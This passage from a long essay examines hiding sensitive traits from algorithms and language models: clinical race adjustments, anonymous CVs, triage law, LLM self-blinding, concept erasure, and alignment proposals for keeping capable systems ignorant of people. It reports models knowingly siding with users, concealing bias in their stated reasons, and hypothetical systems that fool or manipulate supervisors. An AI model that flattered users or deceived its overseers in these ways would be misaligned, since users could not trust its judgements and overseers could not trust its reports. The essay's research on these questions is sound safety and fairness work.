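In the cancer-recurrence models, race mainly corrected the level of risk. It can also show how far to trust another input. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data on 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, about 69% of them Black. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years, based partly on whether a close relative had had the disease.

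Black participants reported a family history of the cancer less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them went on to develop it. They also answered "don't know" more often. When a patient reports no family history, it may therefore mean that nobody in the family had cancer, or that the patient was never told about it. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants.

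A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, which here was an increase of about 26% in the odds. The model therefore lowered a Black patient's predicted risk too much when the family history was blank. When the researchers added race to the model, the share of Black people in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

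Unreliable records explain only part of that increase. The model with race also added a fixed amount to Black participants' predicted risk, which may reflect less screening or worse access to care. The difference in what family history predicted remained when Zink and colleagues controlled for income, education and insurance, and when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer. Better records would remove the need for the adjustment, but a clinic that has only today's records may serve its Black patients worse if it withholds race from the model.

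*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that withholding a trait can even create a gap between groups that was not in the data. In its example, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the men and half of the women are talented. Talented students pass 95% of the time and the others 5% of the time, whatever their sex, so men and women pass equally often.

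The model's only evidence is an earlier test that is biased against women. All talented men pass it, but only 90% of talented women do. Untalented students of either sex pass it 5% of the time. The table gives the most accurate prediction of each student's chance of passing the final test.

| Result of the earlier test | Model without sex | Model with sex: men | Model with sex: women |
|---|---|---|---|
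| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Average prediction | men 0.520, women 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A man who failed the earlier test is certainly untalented, but a woman who failed it may be one of the talented 10% whom the test got wrong. A model given her sex can allow for this, while one without it gives her the same score as the man and, on average, rates women 4 percentage points below men. The shift in proxy weights described earlier occurs only if the withheld trait helps predict the outcome once the other inputs are known. Sex does so here, even though men and women do equally well, because it affects how to interpret the test result.

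The general result covers models trained to minimize a measure of error, such as squared error, that is lowest when they predict the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If sex is one of the inputs, the best predictions for women average to women's actual average outcome, and likewise for men. The model therefore cannot add to the gap between women and men in its training data, but it will reproduce any gap already there, including one that past discrimination caused.

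The guarantee also disappears if the model has to give a yes-or-no answer. In another example by Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have a degree in maths, and the rest have one in statistics. Maths graduates pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no model predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, so a gap of 1.2 percentage points between men's and women's actual pass rates becomes a gap of 60 points in the predictions. Telling the model the applicants' sex would not reduce this gap, because sex does not improve the predictions once the degree is known.

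To find out how common the problem might be, the team generated 1,000 random models in which withholding a trait could create a gap under the better-behaved kind of training. The gap exceeded 0.01 in 16% of them. Random models are a weak guide to real data, but the effect does not seem to be universal.

### Recruiters who know less

Researchers have also tested what people do when information is withheld from them. In France, the public employment service sent employers either ordinary CVs or anonymous ones, without names, addresses and other personal details. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon evaluated the experiment in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). Firms could refuse to take part, and those that took part received one kind of CV or the other at random.

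Anonymous CVs hurt the applicants they were supposed to help. About one in ten applicants from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods got an interview with an ordinary CV, but only one in 22 did with an anonymous one. For other applicants, anonymity raised the rate from about one in eight to one in six.

The researchers offer two explanations. Recruiters may have made allowances when they knew an applicant's background, for example by giving less weight to a gap in employment or a weak school record if the applicant had had fewer opportunities. The firms that agreed to take part also tended to be those that already treated minority applicants relatively well, so anonymity mostly stopped recruiters from favouring them. The experiment therefore does not show what anonymity would do at firms that discriminate against minorities, where there is more bias to correct.

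American "ban the box" laws withhold a different fact, whether a job applicant has a criminal record. Employers can't ask about it on the application form, but they can usually ask later. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. The applicants were young men with names typical of either Black or white Americans.

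Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before laws removed the question from application forms, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterward, the gap grew to 43%. Agan and Starr conclude that employers probably used race to guess who had a record, and that they exaggerated the difference in conviction rates. The laws may have helped applicants with records, but Black applicants without one could no longer show employers that they had none.

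A machine could repeat both mistakes, though for somewhat different reasons. A hiring model trained with data on race but not criminal records would shift weight onto race, as the employers did. If its data were accurate, it would not exaggerate the link between race and criminal records, but it would still lower the score of every Black applicant without a record. If race were also withheld, the model would rely on weaker proxies, such as postcode.

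Language models may be more like the recruiters, since Wu and Xiao found that the models can also give proxies more weight than the evidence supports. If a model makes allowances only when race is explicit, hiding an applicant's race could remove those allowances, as anonymity may have done in France.

Blinding a machine causes the loss of context seen in the French experiment only if the unblinded machine would have used that context. The cancer model of Zink and colleagues used such context because its designers included a term that let the meaning of family history vary with race. A simple model without such a term would add or subtract the same amount for every member of a group, and could not learn to discount one piece of evidence. Designers can check this before deployment by running the blinded and unblinded versions on the same applicants, whereas employers' behaviour was much harder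 to predict before the laws changed.

### Germany's triage law

Intensive care in a pandemic is a hard case for blinding, because the disputed facts may predict who will survive. In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers had to protect disabled people from discrimination if hospitals ran short of intensive-care beds. The court accepted that doctors could choose between patients based on their current and short-term chance of survival, but warned that doctors might wrongly treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects.

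Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which applied to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. It allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival. Two experienced doctors normally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

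The section barred criteria that "do not affect" a patient's short-term chance of survival, such as disability, age, frailty, quality of life and remaining life expectancy. BAGSO, the German federation of senior citizens' organisations, quotes the wording in its *Stellungnahme zur Verfassungsbeschwerde IfSG*. Other illnesses counted only if they were serious enough to reduce that chance considerably.

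The premise is doubtful for age and frailty, since doctors widely regard both as risk factors for dying in intensive care. A doctor could read the section as barring her from preferring a younger patient because he had more years left to live, but allowing her to use age to estimate a patient's chance of surviving the next few weeks. She could also read it as barring any use of age, so that she had to judge each patient only by organ function and serious illness.

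The stricter reading would lead to more deaths in some cases. Suppose two patients have identical test results, but one is 50 and has a 60% chance of surviving with treatment, while the other is 85 and has a 45% chance. Neither will survive without it. Software that lacked their ages would rate them equally, so the choice between them would be random, which saves 0.525 lives on average. Choosing the younger patient saves 0.60, so choosing at random leads to one more death in about every 13 such decisions. In most real cases the test results would differ, and much of the influence of age would return through them.

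Someone could accept those deaths if they believe an old person should not lose a bed because of how other old people have fared. The case for excluding disability is easier to make, because many disabilities have no bearing on short-term survival. If doctors wrongly believe that they do, withholding a patient's disability can save lives as well as prevent discrimination. Section 5c only instructed doctors, who could still see the patient. Blinded software could follow the stricter reading more reliably, at least for facts that its other inputs did not reveal.

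The Constitutional Court struck down section 5c in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, but it did not decide whether lawmakers may exclude age or frailty. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court held that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. That holding settled the case, so the court did not examine the section's substance. Two of the eight judges dissented.

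The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still applies, and Germany's sixteen states may pass similar rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people called on the states to agree at once on uniform protection. Berlin's government told the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2025), that it would work towards a common rule with the other states. Its drafters will again have to decide whether a doctor may use age as evidence of a patient's chance of survival.

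### When the loss is small

Withholding a fact reduces accuracy only slightly when p(1 − p)γ² is small. One way this happens is that γ is close to zero, meaning the fact predicts almost nothing once the other inputs are known. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that designers can safely remove a protected trait in that case. The model names in Betley and colleagues' grading experiment were also of this kind, since they had no bearing on the quality of the answers.

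The loss is also small when p is close to 0 or 1, because the other inputs then nearly reveal who belongs to the group. But blinding then achieves little, since the system can use those inputs in place of the trait. If removing a trait hardly changes accuracy, the designer should therefore check whether the decisions changed. If they didn't, the system may be using other inputs as proxies for the trait.

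Between these extremes, blinding can reduce a gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. The direct effect of a trait on the gap is proportional to γ, but the increase in squared error from blinding is proportional to γ². Halving γ halves that part of the gap and cuts the increase in error to a quarter. This may help explain why blinding narrowed the gaps with so little loss of accuracy in the 2025 work by Höltgen and Oliver.

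Testing a trait only as a separate input can miss ways in which it matters. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024) reports a model for predicting who has advanced growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The model included race even though the selection procedure had not chosen it, and race made no significant difference to the odds. But separate models for Black and white patients had only age and years of smoking in common. Family history appeared only in the model for white patients, much as in the work of Zink and colleagues. The procedure may have dropped some inputs by chance, but a designer who tested race only as a separate input would not have noticed the difference between the two models.

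## Identities: hiding who is who from a language model

A language model usually learns who someone is from ordinary words in its prompt, such as a name, a pronoun or the phrase "my side of the story". Suppose a manager asks a model whether to promote Maria, and doesn't want the answer to depend on her sex. There are four main ways to try to achieve this:

- Instruction: the manager sends the full description and tells the model to ignore Maria's sex.
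- Imagined ignorance: the manager sends the full description and asks what the model would have answered if it hadn't known her sex.
- Redaction: someone rewrites the description without her name, changes "she" to "they", and sends it to a fresh copy of the model that has seen nothing else.
- Activation editing: the model reads the full description, but software changes the numbers it computes along the way, so that they no longer separate women from men.

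Only redaction and activation editing can blind the model.

### Asking a model to disregard race and gender

Brian Christian and Matan Mazor compared the first three methods in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

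The experimenters used 65 scenarios in which someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the better answer for that person. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, covering men and women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, for a total of 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The experimenters treated the models' answers to these as the truly blinded answers and measured how far the other answers were from them.

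They measured this distance in logits. A logit is the score that a language model gives to a possible next word, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The experimenters subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes":

response = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

A response of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. A shift of 1.34 logits would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer.

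| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what the model would have decided if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full text, followed by a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

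All the attempts to make the models disregard race and gender moved their answers further from the answers they gave when this information was hidden, and asking them to imagine not knowing it moved them furthest. A distance of 9.24 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000.

A greater distance doesn't necessarily mean more discrimination. The three instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen favoured women slightly more under two of them. Part of the extra distance was a general shift towards "yes". The distance also doesn't show how many decisions changed, since a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 99.99% to 99.5% has moved almost 4 logits but still answers "yes".

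An instruction can also reverse a bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1's response was 0.67 logits higher for men than for women. When it was instructed to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, its response was 1.95 logits lower for men than for women.

For the last row of the table, the experimenters placed a redacted version of the scenario after the full one and told the model to consider only the redacted text. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the model's answers were still far from those it gave when blinded. Redaction therefore seems to require a new conversation that doesn't contain the full scenario.

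### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for consulting a fresh copy of itself. The model writes a prompt without the sensitive facts, the copy answers it, and the model reads that answer before giving its own.

The models did not use the tool often. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told to imagine not knowing them, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told not to discriminate, both models almost never used it.

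Their redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 always removed explicit mentions of race and gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls when told to ignore this information and in 18% when told to imagine not knowing it. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of its calls, respectively, and sometimes stated the person's race or gender outright. Some calls left out the question the copy was supposed to answer.

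To test how well correct redaction could work, the experimenters supplied the redacted prompts and gave the models the copy's answers to them. Both models mostly adopted those answers. Their responses were then closer to the blinded responses than with any other method tested, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. This supports using redaction when it is done correctly, but these two models could not be relied on to redact prompts themselves.

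### Disputes in which the user is a party

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or side with its user. To measure it, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as shared flats, inheritance and custody. In each prompt, they gave the model both parties' full accounts and asked whose side it would take. They varied which party was the user and which account came first, making 240 prompts in total. A model that judged only the arguments would support a party equally strongly whether or not that party was the user.

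Both models supported a party more when that party was the user, by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Qwen's bias towards the user stayed above 11 logits under every instruction tested. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but an instruction not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.94 logits.

The models showed much less favouritism when they consulted a copy that was given only random letters for the two parties than when they received any instruction alone. Some favouritism remained because the models sometimes overrode the copy in the user's favour. Qwen accepted the copy's verdict 94% of the time when it favoured the user and 89% when it didn't, compared with 83% and 76% for GPT-4.1.

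Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had the copy's unbiased verdict and, in some cases, explicit instructions not to favour the user. But a model might instead combine the copy's verdict with its own leaning, which favours the user. It would then override unfavourable verdicts more often than favourable ones without intending to flatter anyone. In either case, the transcript contains both the copy's verdict and the final answer, so an auditor can count the overrides.

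The models rarely consulted the copy in these disputes without being told to, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. A chatbot that relied on this method would probably need software to make the redacted call automatically. Users can do something similar by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as one between two strangers.

### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

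Instructions can look much more effective in a simple test than they are in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen real IT CVs, changing the names to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompt contained little else, the warnings led the models to treat the groups almost equally.

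The experimenters then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. With details about Meta in the prompt, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in these three disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10%.

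Meta's description of its culture contains phrases about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the bias. Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, but the bias stayed about the same.

Removing the names would not have solved the problem either. In another test, the CVs were anonymous but mentioned a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This preference shrank when the experimenters edited out the models' internal signal for race, which suggests that it was at least partly based on race, though a college can suggest other things too.

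The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

### Linear concept erasure

Redaction can miss a cue such as a college, so some researchers try to remove the trait after the model has read the text. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A trait often corresponds roughly to a direction in these numbers, a weighted sum that tends to be higher for one group than for another.

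An influential method for removing such a direction came from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It protects against linear classifiers, which make predictions from weighted sums of the activations. The team proved that no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess if the groups have the same average activations, and that this is the only way to guarantee it. Their method makes the averages equal in three steps:

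1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
2. Find the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and remove that component from everyone's activations.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance.

The team tested it on BERT, a language model from 2018, by using its activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. After the erasure, linear classifiers could do no better than chance at predicting gender. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose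 to 0.158.

Work on image models shows why equal averages are not enough. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when a trait is linked to what a model has to predict, erasing the trait by equalizing averages must either destroy the useful signal or leave the trait detectable among people with the same outcome.

For example, suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses but only 20% of the men are. After erasure, some weighted sum of the activations is still 1 point higher for nurses than for other people of the same sex. This difference alone would make the women's average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points higher than the men's. Erasure has made the two averages equal, so women must score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession. A classifier can use this gap to tell female nurses from male nurses. Removing the gap too would mean losing the 1-point difference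 that identifies nurses.

He and colleagues propose erasing the trait separately within each outcome group, such as nurses and non-nurses. On chest X-rays, this restored most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The method requires data on both the trait and the outcome, and it doesn't remove what the outcome itself reveals about the trait. More complex classifiers may also recover the trait after either kind of erasure.

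### Editing a model while it reads a CV

Karvonen and Marks used a related method called affine concept editing on four open-weight models. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about Black people and on texts about white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
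3. Find the two groups' average positions along u, and let b be the midpoint between them.
4. When the model reads a CV, move its activations v to that midpoint for every word or part of a word:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the groups' average positions were 6 and 8, the edit would move all activations to 7. Moving them to 0 would also remove the difference, but 0 may be far from any value the model normally computes. When the experimenters tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers.

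The experimenters found the directions for race and gender using short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs and on the college cues. After the edit, differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The next table shows the loss in general ability, measured by the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

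| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss was negligible for two models but 3.7 percentage points for the smallest. An exam score might not reflect more specific losses. For example, a model that cannot distinguish men from women may give worse answers to medical questions where sex matters, so a designer might want to switch the edit on only for decisions such as hiring.

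The method requires access to a model's internal computations, which customers who pay to use a company's model usually don't get. The edited models treated the groups almost equally, which shows that any remaining information about race or gender had little effect on these decisions, but not that all of it was removed.

Unlike blinding, a related method still gives the model the person's sex but retrains it to drop a stereotype. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to stop associating wealth with men and poverty with women. This reduced the measured stereotype by up to 94.9%. In tasks such as predicting income, it also improved demographic parity by up to 82% without reducing accuracy. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction.

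### Hiding the author from a model that grades

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade texts, including texts by other models. Earlier research suggested that models prefer their own writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this preference depends on the work or on the label attached to it. To rule out differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

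When the selections had no labels, the models did not favour their own. This result accounts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excludes two judges that hardly distinguished between selections. The team then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of their true source.

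Withholding the label worked here even though the selections still contained clues to their source. A simple program could identify the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, when guessing among the ten models would be right 10% of the time. The judges apparently missed these clues or did not act on them. Ordinary prose contains more clues, so removing the label might work less well for essays.

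A label can also reach the model by accident. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grade four texts, each out of ten, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they varied a lot between texts. Gemini 4 Argon gave an exam answer 0.24 points more when the name was Chen, and a book extract 0.35 points less. Averaged over all four texts, the difference was about 0.05, so an audit that looked only at averages would have missed most of the effect. Anyone redacting a document should therefore also check its filename and other metadata.

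Again, the models' explanations are little help in detecting bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models judged texts more favourably when they were labelled as the work of an expert or a human, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons.

### Identity that returns through memory

Many assistants now store information about their users between conversations. This can cause what *PersistBench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or personal trait influences an answer that should be neutral. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that use a memory system with models that reread the earlier chats. The models with memory systems deferred more to users' misconceptions, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models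 generally agreed with users more when they had stored user profiles, but Llama 4 Scout did not.

Redacting a prompt therefore doesn't hide who the user is from an assistant that can look the user up in its memory. The copy of the assistant that receives the prompt needs to start without that memory.

Leaving a fact out of a conversation may not keep it out of the assistant's memory either. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. The researchers measured how many of these attributes a model could infer from the assistant's records.

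The records revealed more over time when the assistant could consult its memory during sessions. For example, if a user mentioned changing shifts, the assistant might later assume shift work in its advice. The user might then confirm this and add a detail, which also went into the records. More than a third of the assistant's responses reused a value from an earlier session in a similar way. Refusing to discuss an attribute didn't reliably protect users, because the model then became more likely to infer a sensitive value, such as having no health insurance.

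Kaneko and colleagues tried redacting either the users' messages or the stored summaries. Both methods made the records less revealing but removed most of the benefit of memory for keeping conversations coherent. They got better results by instructing the assistant not to state an attribute, assume it or ask the user to confirm it unless the user raised it first. This reduced what the records revealed to about the level without memory, and kept most of memory's improvement in quality.

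This does not necessarily contradict Christian and Mazor's finding that redaction works much better than instructions. Kaneko and colleagues told the model what not to mention, which is an easier rule to follow than Christian and Mazor's rule about what may influence its judgement. They did not test whether the assistant's advice still depended on the attributes it had stopped mentioning.

### Agents that look things up

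Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as web search, can also find identifying details that were removed from their input. Suppose a recruitment agent receives a CV without a name and opens the applicant's website to check a project. The website shows her name and photograph. To keep her identity hidden, the agent's designers would have to redact the results of every tool as well as the CV, or prevent the agent from looking applicants up.

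Tests of bias in AI agents do not yet cover hiding identities well. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name in each profile to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. It found small but consistent differences in four of its hiring tests, where profiles with names typical of white men received the lowest scores. The differences were less than a third of the normal variation between repeated runs.

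Such small effects are hard to measure. In an earlier draft, the team divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so chance explained nearly all of that ratio.

Despite its name, the benchmark does not run agents through several steps. In one condition the models could ask for more information, but they received none and had to decide anyway. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a search would reveal a name removed from the file.

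## Hiding facts about people from highly capable systems

The methods described so far hide particular facts, such as a name or a patient's race, from systems that know a great deal about people in general. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, suggest that a highly capable system might be safer if it knew little about human beings. They mainly want to stop the system from deceiving or manipulating people, whereas a designer who hides race from dispatch software wants to stop it from favouring one patient over another.

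### Systems without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged researchers to put more work into systems without human models. They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that captures how people think or what they want or approve of. Their main example is a highly capable system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The engineers don't fully trust it, so they first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments.

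Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a design that looks good to the engineers should reassure them more if the system that produced it has no human model. Such a system has no information about what the engineers find convincing, so if its design looks good to them, it probably is. A system with that information may produce designs that appeal to the engineers but would serve passengers badly.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let g be the share of a system's designs that are good, and f the share of its bad designs that look good to the engineers. If every good design also looks good, then:

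P(good | looks good) = g / (g + (1 − g)f)

| | System with a human model | System without one |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are good (g) | 50% | 20% |
| Bad designs that look good (f) | 60% | 5% |
| Designs that pass inspection | 80% | 24% |
| Passing designs that are good | 63% | 83% |

The system without a human model produces worse designs here because it has less information about what passengers need, and the engineers have to reject three out of four. But they can put more trust in a design that passes.

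Blinding reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the engineers repeatedly reject bad designs and adjust the system, they gradually select for systems whose designs pass inspection, including bad designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when the engineers adjust the system, while a system with a human model can aim for approval throughout its search.

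Their other main reason is the risk of programming errors. Suppose a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it minimizes what it should maximize. The system will probably just be useless if its objective is about abstract puzzles, but if the objective is about what people want, it will pursue what they most want to avoid. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activities, because it could predict its supervisors' mistakes. Designers can try to remove the motive for manipulation with an objective that ignores some effects of the system's actions, but keeping the system ignorant of people would also remove its means of manipulating them.

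Two further worries are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that models people might develop parts with goals of their own, because people have goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think the second possibility adds only a little risk.

### A system that knows only science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a more specific plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal computations to check that they dealt with nothing else. Hubinger hopes that such a model would be much less able to trick people but could still help cure major illnesses or produce enormous economic gains.

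Hubinger admits several weaknesses in this approach. While working on a permitted problem, the model might create another model that does think about the outside world. Confining a system to science also rules out many of the things people want from AI. A system that must not think about people cannot help to align other AI systems with them, so the technology it produces might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

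Kumar and Garrabrant add that it is hard to give such a system useful work. A transit network is for people, so even describing the task tells the system something about them. Puzzles reveal a little about whoever wrote them. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may be the best method.

Supervising a system can also reveal facts about people to it. If people grade only a physics system's results, it may learn little about them. Correcting the steps of its reasoning as well can help catch right answers reached for bad reasons, but the corrections show the system how people think. A designer may therefore have to choose between a system that knows little about its supervisors and one that they can supervise closely.

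Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether a system will model humans, because a human model is only worth building if it is built well. They expected a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop one than a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world. Developers of today's leading language models have taken the first approach, so anyone who wants a system without a human model would have to build a different kind of system or remove a great deal from the training data.

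### Hiding people so that a model answers honestly

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) examined a narrower use of the same idea. If developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding the answers that human judges think are correct, the model could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what the judges would say. Christiano calls the second strategy the instrumental policy.

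Answering honestly and predicting the judges' answers earn the same reward as long as the judges are right. The two strategies differ when the model has information the judges lack. For example, a dispatcher's map shows that an ambulance has arrived, but the model has worked out from other data that it is stuck in traffic. When asked whether the ambulance has arrived, an honest model answers no, while a model that predicts the dispatcher's answer says yes.

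A model that knew too little about people to predict their answers might find honesty easier to learn. Christiano doubts that developers could rely on this, for three reasons:

- The environment leaks. Anything people have made contains clues about how they think and which concepts they find natural. A model could use those clues to predict the judges better, and might end up with a strategy somewhere between honesty and prediction. Christiano thinks a moderate leak might be harmless but would not be comfortable with it.
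- The training answers leak. By comparing what it observed with what the judges answered, the model can learn how their picture of the world differs from its own. In the ambulance example, enough answers would show that dispatchers believe the map. The developers can't withhold these answers, because the model learns from them.
- The method depends on a fixed set of secrets, and the system trying to work them out keeps getting better. Christiano compares this to "security through obscurity", which means protecting something by hiding how the protection works.

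He concludes that hiding information is probably not a good solution, and prefers methods that would work even if the model understood people well. But he might return to hiding information if every other approach failed, because it defeats his particular arguments for why honest answers are hard to obtain.

### Training against an extractor

One commenter on Christiano's post suggested looking for designs in which a system forgets a fact no matter how often someone repeats it. A reply described how developers might train for this. A second program, the adversary, reads the model's internal states while the model works and tries to extract the hidden fact. The developers then train the model so that the adversary fails.

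The measure behind this proposal is mutual information. Write X for the hidden fact and Z for the model's internal states:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the fact before anyone looks at the internal states, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If the two are equal, the internal states contain no information about the fact.

This works for a fact that varies at random. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients the file lists first, and the developers don't want the model's assessments to depend on the order. They can toss the coin again for every training example and hide the result from the adversary. If the adversary still predicts the order correctly only half the time after long training, it has found no trace of the toss.

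General facts about people are the same in every training example, so H(X) is zero, and the mutual information is zero however much the model has learned about people. To make these facts vary, the developers would need to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of people, which they can't do. They could instead test the adversary on questions about human beings, but it might learn the answers independently, and then its success wouldn't show that the model had stored them. If the developers prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, it may be too weak to extract facts that the model stores in a complicated form. Concept erasure has the same weakness against complex classifiers.

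### Removing a subject from the training data

Experiments on dangerous knowledge provide some evidence on whether a model can stay ignorant of a whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. For safety, they tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

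The filter first flagged documents containing at least two blocklisted terms. The stricter version removed all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

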